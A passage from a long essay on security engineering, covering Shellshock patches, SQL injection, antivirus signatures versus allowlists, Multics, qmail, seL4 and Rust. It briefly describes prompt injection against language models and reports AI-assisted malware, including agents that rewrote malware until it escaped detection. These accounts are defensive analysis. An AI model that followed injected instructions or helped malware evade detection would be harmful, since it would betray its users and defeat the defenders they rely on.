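The people who prepared the first patch had considered something like Weimer's repair. According to Chazelas, in *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond* (2014), Weimer suggested several ways of shielding the parser on September 13, the day after the report. Others in the private discussion objected that such a change could break existing scripts, might take a long time to do properly and was too radical for a patch release. They also worried that the bug would leak, partly because Chazelas had put a working attack in the subject line of an email to a large group. Someone reviewed the parser and found no compelling reason to think the small fix inadequate. Chazelas later said they had made a "rushed bad decision" to fix the obvious problem first and assume that the parser would be safe until they could do the rest.

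They were right to want a quick patch, because anyone who learned of the original bug could take over a vulnerable server with one line of text, and everybody agreed on how to fix it. But they could probably have released a rough version of the structural repair at the same time. The private discussion had lasted 12 days, and Weimer posted a rough version less than 23 hours after the announcement. Red Hat sent it to customers about 17 hours later.

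Doing it in a hurry caused problems, though. On September 26, a Red Hat customer who had installed the new bash found that scheduled jobs no longer ran, as Paul Novarese reported in *Regression from bash function mangling patch breaks "at" jobs*. The program `at`, which runs commands at a set time, saves the environment by writing a shell command to recreate each variable. A name that ends in `()` isn't valid in such a command, so bash stopped with a syntax error. Weimer admitted that "() was a poor choice as the suffix". Ramey, in *Bash ShellShock patches break "at" job submission of bash scripts* (2014), blamed `at`, which also relied on a wrong assumption about the environment. Its developers changed `at` to skip the variables that bash couldn't read.

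Different versions of the repair were also incompatible, because a copy of bash with one naming convention ignores functions from a copy with another. Red Hat put `()` at the end of the name, the official bash used `%%`, and Apple chose a different beginning and ending with angle brackets. Tomas Hoger said in *Healing the bash fork* (2014) that Apple's choice made the incompatibility worse. Chazelas would have preferred to put all the functions in a single variable with a fixed name, which would have avoided odd names, but he expected that to take more time to write and test than was available.

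The small patch also broke some scripts. It limited which function names bash would accept, so scripts that followed Google's advice to use names like `foo::bar` failed. Chazelas blamed the later repair until Zalewski, in the same *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond* discussion (2014), pointed out that the small patch had probably caused the failures. Ramey had already said this in *CVE-2014-6271* (2014), calling it "a pretty bad break with backwards compatibility". Concern about old scripts was therefore a weaker reason for choosing the small patch than it had seemed.

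### The same choice in databases

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. A shop's website might look up a customer called Ada with this command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ada'`

Suppose the program makes the command by pasting whatever the visitor typed between the two quotation marks. A visitor can then type `x' OR '1'='1`, and the database receives:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

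Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every customer and the database returns the whole list. This attack is called SQL injection. As with Shellshock, the computer treated part of the visitor's data as a command.

One defence is to filter the visitor's text, for example by deleting quotation marks. That stops this attack, but it also turns O'Brien into OBrien. This filter doesn't help if the program looks up customers by number, because numbers in SQL don't need quotation marks and a visitor can type `0 OR 1=1`. The programmer can block that too, and then the next trick, a habit Ranum called "Enumerating Badness".

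A parameterized query keeps the command and the visitor's text apart:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`

The program gives the database this command and supplies the value for the question mark separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats `x' OR '1'='1` as a name and finds no customer with that name. O'Brien can log in without trouble. Nobody has to predict what an attacker will type, but the programmer has to use a parameter every time, and the database software has to keep the command and the value separate correctly.

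The database MySQL has offered this method since 2004. Twenty years later, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), CISA and the FBI were still asking software companies to adopt it. They called filtering "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale", and said attackers can often get around it. They wrote the alert after criminals used SQL injection in 2023 to steal data through a file-transfer program made by Progress. That attack affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to figures from the security company Emsisoft in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

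The flaw is still common. It ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. In 2026, GCVE listed 28,615 known vulnerabilities of this type. These counts include only reported flaws, so they don't measure what share of programs are vulnerable, and they grow as people look harder. But they do show that many programmers still paste text into commands two decades after a good structural repair became available. CISA and the FBI therefore want companies to give their programmers tools that use parameterized queries by default, and to check for them in every proposed code change.

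A parameter can stand for a value, such as a name or a price, but not for the name of a column. If a website lets visitors choose which column to sort by, the program has to put that choice into the command itself, and the safe way is to accept only names from a short allowlist. In February 2026, GCVE published a critical flaw in this part of a query in FacturaScripts, a free accounting program.

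Some systems mix commands and data much more thoroughly. Wheeler points out that fonts and PDF files can contain code, and suggests running that code where it can't reach anything else. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a language model reads. This is hard to stop by separating instructions from data, because the model reads both as one stream of text.

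## Antivirus signatures and lists of approved programs

Traditional antivirus software works like a filter that deletes quotation marks from a visitor's text, but it checks files and looks for many dangerous patterns instead of one. When an antivirus company obtains new malware (software written to do harm), its analysts pick out a signature, a pattern that appears in that malware and not in ordinary programs. The company sends the signature to its customers, and a scanner on each machine blocks any file that contains it. The signatures make up a denylist, so a program that matches none of them can run.

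Fred Cohen (1984) gave an example in *Cure of Computer Viruses* of how little an attacker has to change. Cohen defined a virus as a program that copies itself into other programs. Every program infected by his sample virus began with the line 1234567, so a defender could replace the computer's "run" command with one that refused any program starting with that line. An attacker who knew this could get the virus to run by changing the line to 123456. Another of Cohen's viruses inserts random, useless statements between its own whenever it copies itself, so every copy looks different but does the same harm.

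### A program that does the opposite of the verdict

Cohen also proved that no program can detect every virus without error. The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose that D is a perfect detector. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers whether the program is a virus.
2. An attacker writes a program called CV, for "contradictory virus", which runs D on CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing more. It infects nothing, so it isn't a virus, and D was wrong.
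4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

Since D gets CV wrong whatever it answers, no perfect detector can exist.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, David Evans derives the same result from Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans takes any program P and adds a final step that infects a file. The combined program infects something only if P stops, so a perfect virus detector could be used to determine whether P stops. P might itself be a virus, which would spoil the test, so Evans first redirects everything P writes to a temporary copy of the files and discards the copy afterwards. This redirection is also useful outside the proof, because it protects the real files without anyone having to decide whether P is a virus.

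The theorem implies only that a detector which always gives an answer will be wrong about at least one program, not that it will be wrong often. A detector could be right about every program that anyone ever runs and still fail on CV. It could also avoid missing any virus by calling every program a virus, or avoid false alarms by calling none a virus. An allowlist is close to calling every program a virus, with exceptions for the few that somebody has approved.

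The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a detector could in principle run each program until the program stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. But even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so this is impractical.

Signature scanners fail for a more ordinary reason, which is that attackers can buy the same scanner as everyone else, test their malware on it and keep changing the malware until the scanner misses it. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted using knowledge of the defence. A real attacker can consult the detector before releasing anything, unlike CV, which consults it while running.

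### How long new attacks ran, and how many there are now

No company can write a signature for an attack it has never seen. The best-known measurement of how long such attacks last is dated, covering 2008 to 2011. Bilge and Dumitras (2013) describe it in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*. They first published the study in 2012, using records from 11 million computers that ran products from the antivirus company Symantec. They define a zero-day attack as one that uses a software flaw before the public knows about it. They started with flaws that had since become public, found the malicious files that Symantec had linked to each one, and searched old download records for each file's first appearance.

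The study found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Attacks on 15 of the flaws hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers in the study, which may help explain why they stayed hidden. Once a flaw became public, the volume of attacks using it grew by up to 100,000 times.

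Eighteen is a small sample, and the method missed most of the zero-days that Symantec's analysts had listed for those years, including attacks through web pages and malware that rewrote itself. Bilge and Dumitras treat their durations as lower bounds because some attacks may have started before the records began.

More recent figures count attacks but don't measure how long they lasted. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that Google's threat analysts tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. (Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was available.) Twenty-one of the 90 were in security and networking products, some of them meant to keep attackers out. These totals include only attacks that somebody noticed.

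*Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. These totals include flaws that attackers began exploiting only after disclosure. Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a flood of zero-days.

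### Malware that AI rewrites

Cohen's 1984 virus could vary itself, but only by adding junk at random. An AI model can rewrite the working parts too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script that requests new code from Google's Gemini model to get past antivirus software. One version prompted the model to rewrite the whole script every hour. PROMPTFLUX was still experimental, with some features unfinished or switched off, and couldn't break into a computer or network in that state.

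By May 2026, Google had linked two other AI-assisted malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, to attacks on Ukrainian organisations by groups with suspected ties to Russia. Both contained decoy code to make them look harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that LONGSTREAM had 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time. CANFAIL's comments, apparently written by the model that wrote the code, identified which blocks were unused.

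Antipov (2026), in *Касперский нашёл вредонос?* ("Has Kaspersky found the malware?"), summarises a September 2026 report by Anthropic on attackers who had misused its Claude models over the previous months. AI agents watched for signs that security software had detected the attackers' tools. They then worked out which parts had triggered detection, changed those parts, and rebuilt and resent the malware until it escaped detection. The attackers used the results in real attacks. A new signature used to force attackers to do a lot of manual work. Anthropic thinks that, at least in theory, attackers can now adapt faster than defenders can release and install signatures.

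So far, though, most AI-linked malware doesn't seem to reach computers in real use. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed 405 samples and found only 12 (about 3%) that had. This is somewhat reassuring about the typical sample, but the collection can only include malware that somebody has found.

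### Thirty good programs against 75,000 bad ones

Ranum objected to "Enumerating Badness" partly because the list was so long. In 2005, when he wrote *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a typical antivirus package covered more than 75,000 viruses. He had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer, and he thought it was silly to track 75,000 viruses when anyone could track 30 legitimate programs and block everything else. Blocking everything else would also stop spyware and malware that nobody had identified yet.

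Ranum had tried both approaches. In 1994 he wrote a firewall that searched its activity logs for signs of trouble. The first version looked for events he knew were bad. The second discarded entries he knew were uninteresting and showed him the rest, which revealed problems he would never have thought to look for. Later he worked on a banking website that accepted only requests matching a complete list of correctly formed addresses and sent all others to a locked-down server. He says the site held up well, but this is one consultant's account of his own work on a single site.

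Comparing 75,000 bad programs with 30 good ones makes allowlisting look easier than it is. An antivirus company compiles its list once and sells it to millions of people, for $29.95 a year in Ranum's example. The 30 good programs differ between owners, so each owner needs a separate list, and many entries change when programs update. The allowlist's shortness matters less than the fact that attackers can write new bad programs whenever they like but can't normally add them to the approved list.

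Government agencies now mostly share Ranum's view, at least for organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises Australian organisations on computer security, includes allowlisting in its Essential Eight, a set of basic protections. In the 2010s it said that four measures would stop at least 85% of the intrusions it dealt with: allowlisting, patching applications, patching operating systems and limiting administrators' privileges. The figure is based on real attacks, but it covers all four measures together, so we can't tell from it how much allowlisting contributes.

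NIST was more cautious in its 2015 guide to allowlisting. It advised organisations to weigh the extra security against the disruption, and to start in a monitoring mode that records what the allowlist would have blocked. It also warned against identifying programs only by file name or location, since an attacker may be able to give malware an approved name or put it in an approved folder.

### What an approved program can still do

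A signature scanner protects a computer only if the antivirus company already knows about every bad program that arrives. An allowlist replaces that assumption with another, that approved programs are harmless. "Harmless" is too vague by the standard Yudkowsky's Coral applies to safety stories. The owner needs to state more specific assumptions, such as that the publisher's build system is free of intruders and that no approved program will carry out instructions from an unapproved file.

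That last statement is often false. Many approved programs, such as bash, exist to run other people's instructions. QUIETVAULT, another malware family in Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2025 report, is written in JavaScript, which needs another program to run it. If that program is on the allowlist and the allowlist doesn't check scripts, QUIETVAULT can run. It steals login credentials for software developers' accounts, then uses AI tools that the victim has already installed to search the computer for more secrets. Those tools may well be on the allowlist too, for good reasons.

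An approved program can also have flaws. The zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras found include some in Microsoft Excel and Adobe's PDF reader, which most offices would approve. When someone opens a malicious spreadsheet, the only program running is Excel, so the allowlist doesn't block it. The allowlist may still stop the attack if the attacker then tries to save and run a new program.

In 2020, SolarWinds customers learned that they couldn't rely on the publisher either. Attackers had broken into the company's build system and hidden a backdoor in updates for Orion, its network management program. SolarWinds unknowingly signed and distributed the updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. An allowlist that trusted SolarWinds's signature would have let the backdoor in. A stricter one, with a fingerprint for each approved file, would have blocked the update until an administrator approved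 it, and most administrators would have approved it because it did come from SolarWinds.

XZ Utils is a free compression tool found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and became one of its maintainers, so they didn't need to break in to put a hidden backdoor in the versions they released in 2024. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, which led him to find the backdoor before it spread widely. Felten thought people should look into small anomalies of this kind even when they do no damage.

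Attacks through trusted software continue. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who compromise AI software and the components it depends on, then try to reach the rest of the victim's network. An allowlist still greatly reduces the number of programs an attacker can use, but approving a program also means trusting the people who write it, the systems they build it on and whoever can send out its next update.

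### Who can live with default deny

Ranum's critics mostly accepted that default deny is safer, but doubted that ordinary organisations could manage it. One of them told Ranum on a security mailing list that only default permit could scale, because a company with 1,000 users who need 1,000 programs would otherwise have to make a million separate decisions about who can run what. Ranum (2005), in *Re: Hacking's American as Apple Cider*, replied that many organisations give everyone the same set of programs, which cuts the million decisions to 1,000. He admitted that a lot of users hate this, but had little sympathy for them.

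Daniel Miessler, a security writer, had more sympathy for administrators, who look after software that other people wrote and can barely get patches installed, let alone redesign the whole system. He thought Ranum's ideas belonged in the design of future products. The programming blog Coding Horror took the middle position that denylists are fine for spot fixes but fatally flawed as the main defence. It also credited Microsoft with improving Windows by switching features off by default, starting with Windows Server 2003.

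Ordinary people have since accepted something close to default deny on their phones, where somebody else maintains the list. An iPhone normally runs only apps that Apple has approved. Most Android users get their apps from Google's store, although they can install others. The owner doesn't have to know how to recognize a safe program. In exchange, a company decides what people can run on their own phones, which developers and competition authorities have complained about for years.

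These stores hold well over a million apps, so reviewers are bound to miss some bad ones. Phones therefore also limit what an approved app can do. Each app runs in its own compartment, called a sandbox, and needs permission to use things like the camera or the contact list. This addresses a complaint that Dinis Cruz (2005) made in the same mailing-list discussion as Ranum, that most security decisions were binary. The choice was whether to run a program with full privileges, when most programs could do their job with far fewer.

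The sandbox seems to make attackers work harder. Charrier and colleagues found that several attacks on phones in 2025 needed a chain of three or more flaws. This is one reason their count of zero-days in phone operating systems rose from nine to 15, so a higher count can partly reflect a better defence. Other attackers needed only one flaw because they wanted only what a single app could access.

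### Watching what a program does

Security software now also watches what programs do while they run. Malware that steals documents has to open them and send them somewhere, even if an attacker rewrites its code to get past a signature scanner. The attacker therefore has to change the malware's behavior as well as its code.

Cohen thought that perfect detection by behaviour was impossible too. His example was a compiler, which turns source code into a working program and counts as a virus by his definition if it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does this depends on the code someone gives it, so a detector would have to judge that code in advance, which the theorem rules out. Evans, however, sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector couldn't be perfect. Cohen's detector has to predict what a program will do, while Evans's waits until the program tries to do something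 harmful and then stops it. Someone still has to define "harmful", which is hard because a compiler can have good reasons to do the same thing as a virus.

In practice, detectors look for behaviour that is rare in normal use, and this produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million new programs are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It catches 99 malicious programs and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more malware.

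Attackers can adapt to behavioural detection as well. Cohen pointed out that an attacker who knows the threshold can write a virus that stays below it. But a virus that must infect files slowly to avoid notice does less damage in the meantime, whereas changing 1234567 to 123456 did not limit the virus.

Bilge and Dumitras recommended reputation systems, which score a file partly by how many other computers have it. If malware rewrites itself so that every copy is different, almost no other computer has the same file, and the change that defeats the signature can make the file more suspicious. New and specialised software is also rare, so its makers have to earn a good score some other way.

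All of this requires monitoring software on the machine. Most routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a company's network can't run it. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and think the true number was higher, because intruders are hard to notice without monitoring.

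## Software patched after release and software built to be secure

Antivirus software tries to keep attackers away from programs that have holes. The company that makes a program can also remove the holes, and usually does so after release, as people find them. Security professionals call it "penetrate and patch" when the company has people break into its own software to find holes to fix. Ranum put this on his list of dumb ideas, but the criticism goes back to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

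### Breaking into Multics

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of experts on whether the computers of the day could keep Top Secret files from a user who could write programs on the same machine. "Tiger teams" of friendly attackers had been testing such systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson accepted that this proved the systems insecure, but doubted that fixing the holes the teams found would make the systems secure. A team's results depend on who is in it, and nobody can tell whether it found every hole. If a team failed to break in, the owner still would not know whether the system was secure.

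The Air Force officers Paul Karger and Roger Schell then attacked Multics, an operating system designed from the start with security as a main goal. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, described holes in its hardware, software and procedures. They estimated that the work took at most 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time, and they stopped after finding one hole in each area they examined. Honeywell, which sold Multics, was meanwhile moving it to a new computer whose hardware happened to close every hole they had reported, but a quick look at the new version turned up others. MIT, which helped develop Multics, kept its own list of known holes that it hadn't yet fixed, and by 1974 that list had reached its sixth version (Saltzer, 1974, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*).

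Some holes are almost impossible to find by trying to break in. Karger and Schell planted a trap door, a hidden piece of code that gives an attacker access, and made it respond only to a 72-bit key. A tester guessing at random would have about 4.7 × 10^21 keys to try. They put another, harmless trap door into the development system at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), nobody noticed it until about a year after their earlier report, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

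The break-ins were still useful. Honeywell had turned down an Air Force proposal to improve Multics because it thought the system was secure enough, and the attacks were meant to provide evidence that it wasn't.

Anderson's alternative was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It must meet three conditions: nobody can tamper with it, no program can bypass it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, failed the second condition because it switched off its memory checks while doing work for users, and the third because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

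Karger and Schell wrote that controls which depend on anticipating every kind of access turn security into "a battle of wits". A reference monitor avoids this by applying the same check to every access. But Anderson listed the assumptions it depends on: the system has correctly identified each user, guards protect the building, nobody can tamper with the communication lines, and the hardware works. The people who build it must also be trustworthy, since any of them could add a trap door.

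The Air Force ended its project to rebuild Multics around such a mechanism in 1976, so Multics never tested the idea fully.

### Bernstein's mail program

Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician, started writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, the most popular mail server at the time. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he reported that nobody had found one and raised the offer to $1,000. He knew of four bugs of any kind in the qmail 1.0 releases, while Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds for versions of about the same age.

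Bernstein credits this record to having few bugs in a small amount of code. The number of bugs is roughly the bug rate times the amount of code, so a programmer can reduce it by lowering the rate or writing less code. The 1998 version of qmail had 124,540 words and that year's Sendmail had 232,188, partly because qmail lets the operating system do jobs that Sendmail does for itself. For example, Sendmail has its own code to check whether a user may read a file of delivery instructions. qmail starts a delivery program under that user's account, and the operating system does the checking. Bernstein also left features out because "Security holes can't show up in features that don't exist."

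Bernstein's third method is to reduce the amount of trusted code, which is code that could break the user's security if it misbehaved. In 2003 a researcher found that attackers could take over a machine through the part of Sendmail that extracts an address from a message. Bernstein suggests restricting that code so that it can only read the message and print one address. An attacker who took complete control of the code could then choose which address it prints, but whoever writes the message can already do that.

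This is stricter than removing privileges a program doesn't need, which Bernstein considers a distraction. The Netscape browser had a helper program that looked up internet addresses, and researchers stopped it from reading the disk. A bug in the helper still let an attacker send the user's web connections to the wrong place. Bernstein says qmail's separation of privileges contributed nothing to its security record.

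The guarantee covers only attempts to use qmail to steal or corrupt other users' data. It excludes flaws in the operating system and network, and attacks that only stop the mail. It also assumes limited memory, because qmail stores the lengths of its arrays as 32-bit numbers, which can't go above about 4.3 billion. In 2005 Georgi Guninski reported that a long enough input would overflow them. Bernstein denied that this was a problem, saying that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each copy of the program that receives mail.

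He was right about that program but not about the one that delivers mail to local users. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) reports that every qmail package its researchers examined limited the memory of the receiving program but not of the delivery program. The researchers sent a message with a header line almost 4 gigabytes long. To make room for a line, qmail requests the required size plus an eighth, here about 4.5 gigabytes. That was too large for the 32-bit number holding the size, which wrapped around to about half a gigabyte, and qmail copied nearly 4 gigabytes into that space. By choosing what the excess overwrote, the researchers could run commands as almost any user on a standard Debian installation.

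Bernstein replied that he had published the assumption years earlier, and that he ran every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended this to others. Qualys told Guninski that Bernstein hadn't paid the reward because he blamed the operating system's startup scripts, and that any reward would belong to Guninski anyway. By the standard of Yudkowsky's Coral, Bernstein was right to write the assumption down, but other people had to make it true on each machine, and they didn't. Qualys offered a patch that makes qmail refuse any single request for about 256 megabytes or more, so qmail's safety no longer depends on those scripts.

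There are other reasons not to make too much of qmail's record. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, accuses Bernstein of comparing qmail only with Sendmail and ignoring newer rivals such as Postfix. Bernstein also stopped updating qmail in 1998. In *Daniel Bernstein*, a discussion of the paper, a reader called TRS-80 (2007) complained that users who wanted newer features such as encrypted connections had to play "patch roulette" with other people's additions. The 2020 attack supports this complaint. Debian had added a third-party program that should have rejected the attackers' strange mail address, but a bug made the program accept it.

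### A proof for the core of a system

The seL4 kernel comes closer to what Anderson wanted. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the whole machine, and seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a computer-checked proof that this code meets its specification. Unlike testing, which can try only some inputs, the proof covers every input, so it rules out buffer overflows like qmail's.

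The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the startup code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Researchers later checked the compiled program directly for some processors, so the proof no longer relied on the compiler there. The specification also has to describe what people want, and it didn't cover information that leaks through timing, as in the Spectre attacks on processors that became public in 2018. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, nearly half of which went into tools and methods that others could reuse.

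DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried seL4 and related methods on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. One was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team of professional attackers could easily have taken over the original. Engineers then rebuilt its software, using seL4 to separate the parts of the mission computer, and gave the red team six weeks to attack it. The attackers started with control of the part that ran the camera, and could crash it but couldn't get out of it to interfere with the flight.

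By Anderson's argument, six weeks of failed attacks don't prove much. This result is better evidence than most because the engineers had a proof that the barrier should hold, and the attackers started right next to it. Most of the helicopter's software had no such proof, so the design relied on seL4 keeping the parts separate and on the engineers allowing only safe connections between them. A proof about software also wouldn't help against someone who jammed the radio link.

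### New Android code in Rust

Few companies will spend 20 person-years proving 8,700 lines of code correct. It takes less work to use a programming language that prevents memory-safety flaws, a common kind of mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, as in the qmail attack. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics, partly because its language, PL/I, required a maximum length for every string and cut off anything longer. C, the language of most later operating systems, has no such protection.

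Google began moving new code for its Android phones to safer languages around 2019, later including Rust, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. In November 2025 Google reported that it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust and fixed it before release. It estimated that its C and C++ code had about 1,000 such vulnerabilities per million lines.

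These figures depend on the Rust compiler being correct, and on programmers being careful in sections marked "unsafe", where they can turn off some of the compiler's checks. The one near miss was in an unsafe section. Rust also doesn't stop a programmer from giving the wrong person access to a file.

### Mr. Topaz's merchant drones

Yudkowsky's second dialogue about Amber and Coral, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is about whether a team can add security late. Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets, at prices chosen by machine learning. She worries that someone could trick the drones into giving away money. Mr. Topaz, who runs the project, answers that of course nobody will program them to do that. The company plans to start thinking about security once it has a prototype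 and a small pilot market.

Coral thinks the project is hopeless because Topaz is imagining how the drones will work, not how they might fail. Amber objects that a security plan would be wrong anyway, since nobody knows yet how people will use the drones. Coral replies that business plans are always wrong too, but they record a company's main assumptions and help it notice when one turns out to be false.

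Amber asks whether the company could add security afterwards, much as it might put a password on an open system. Coral says robustness can't be added later, because it depends on every part an attacker can reach and every part those parts interact with. The Multics break-ins support this, as does Anderson's warning that a system designed without security has little chance of becoming secure later. But the Android figures show that a company can make an insecure system much safer by changing how it writes new code. The best repair for Shellshock was also a small change, made 25 years late. Adding security later seems to work when all the danger passes through one narrow place, but nobody can count on a system having such a place.

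Coral also estimates that a secure version of a novel project will take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a careless project with the same people and tools. So a one-year project would take at least six extra months, and a six-year project at least two extra years. Coral calls this a very optimistic lower bound, but Yudkowsky gives no data for it. The seL4 proof took far more than 50% extra work, though few secure systems need such a proof.

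Amber wonders whether careful teams might work so cleanly that they finish first. Coral answers that if everyone has the same tools, a team can always make a fast careful method faster by leaving out the care. This is a reasonable argument, but it assumes that leaving out the care saves time. At Google, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and the company had to undo them about a quarter as often. This isn't a controlled comparison, since engineers may have used Rust for different work, but it's some evidence for Amber's idea, at least for flaws that a compiler can catch. Coral says no language will ever make it hard to write bad programs, which is probably true of bad programs in general. But Bernstein wanted languages that make incorrect code harder to write than correct code, and Rust does this for one important class of errors.

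Amber asks Coral to advise Topaz anyway, since even raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. Coral answers in terms of odds. Suppose the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against the drones being secure, and good advice improves them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, still practically zero. A 10% chance means odds of 9 to 1 against, which would require an improvement of more than 100,000 times. For a project that started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement would raise it to about 47%.

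The arithmetic is correct, but Coral made up the million-to-one figure after hearing Amber describe a man Coral had never met. Coral also assumed that advice multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If the drones had one serious hole and the adviser found it, the odds could improve enormously.

Coral says that someone with the deeper skill must be at least a trusted cofounder, because an adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure. She also doubts that investors could recognise such a person, since many successful websites demand a capital letter and a digit in every password. This evidence is weaker than she thinks. Official US guidance had promoted those rules for over a decade, so a site could have consulted a professional and still adopted them. There is also some anecdotal evidence against requiring a cofounder. A commenter described a medical equipment company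 that became reasonably good at security by sending a developer, who wasn't a cofounder, to training and hacker conferences until he could judge consultants and hire specialists.

### Products that can fail and be fixed

Coral accepts that patching is often the right choice. If a product doesn't handle money or valuable data, isn't connected to the internet, has few users and can't hurt anyone, its makers should probably fix bugs as they appear. She would reconsider the drones if they carried only a small part of the company's cash, the company could repay every customer for a day's losses, and someone checked paper receipts daily. A security failure would then cost a limited amount, and people would notice it in time to fix the software.

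Another commenter, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, argued that many large companies are already in this position. Banks lose some money to fraud each year, but it's a tiny share of their costs and they can repay the victims. The commenter argued that if lax security were as dangerous as the experts say, the financial system should be about to collapse. Someone replied that small losses in the past don't show that future losses will be small. A company with good records of its losses can sensibly choose to tolerate them, but it should find out what keeps them small. If it's the amount of work each attack takes, losses could grow when attacks become easier.

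Karger and Schell were less sure that the market had chosen sensibly. Vendors told them that customers wouldn't pay for high security, but customers said no mainstream vendor had ever offered it.

### AI finds flaws and rewrites programs

AI has made it much cheaper to find security flaws like the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them through audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

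The patches seem to have arrived in time, though some large sites had to restrict access while they waited. Anderson's objection still applies, since two fixes don't show that PHP has no other flaws. But if defenders can search a program more thoroughly than attackers can, and the program isn't changing much, they may eventually find most of the flaws an attacker would. That would make patching a better strategy than it was when a tiger team had a few people and a few weeks. Patching helps less if the software's owners are slow to install updates.

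AI also makes it faster to replace a program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript with about 535,000 lines of code, from the language Zig to Rust. If a careful version took 50% longer, as Coral estimates, that would add less than a week. But Coral was talking about novel systems, and the engineer moving Bun could compare the new version with the old one.

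A faithful translation also keeps the original's design flaws. Rust's checks would have stopped qmail from copying 4 gigabytes into half a gigabyte of space, but a faithful Rust version of bash would still have accepted function definitions from untrusted sources. Google found in 2024 that five-year-old code had at most a third as many memory-safety flaws per line as new code, because people had been finding and fixing them. Rewriting an old program in Rust prevents most memory-safety flaws, but it can also bring back other mistakes that years of patching had removed.

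## The September 11 attacks and the diagnosis of failed imagination

Ordinary paranoia works only if somebody imagines the attack in advance. A successful attack can lead people to conclude that nobody imagined it and that they should imagine harder next time. The official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 came close to this conclusion. That day, 19 al Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania.

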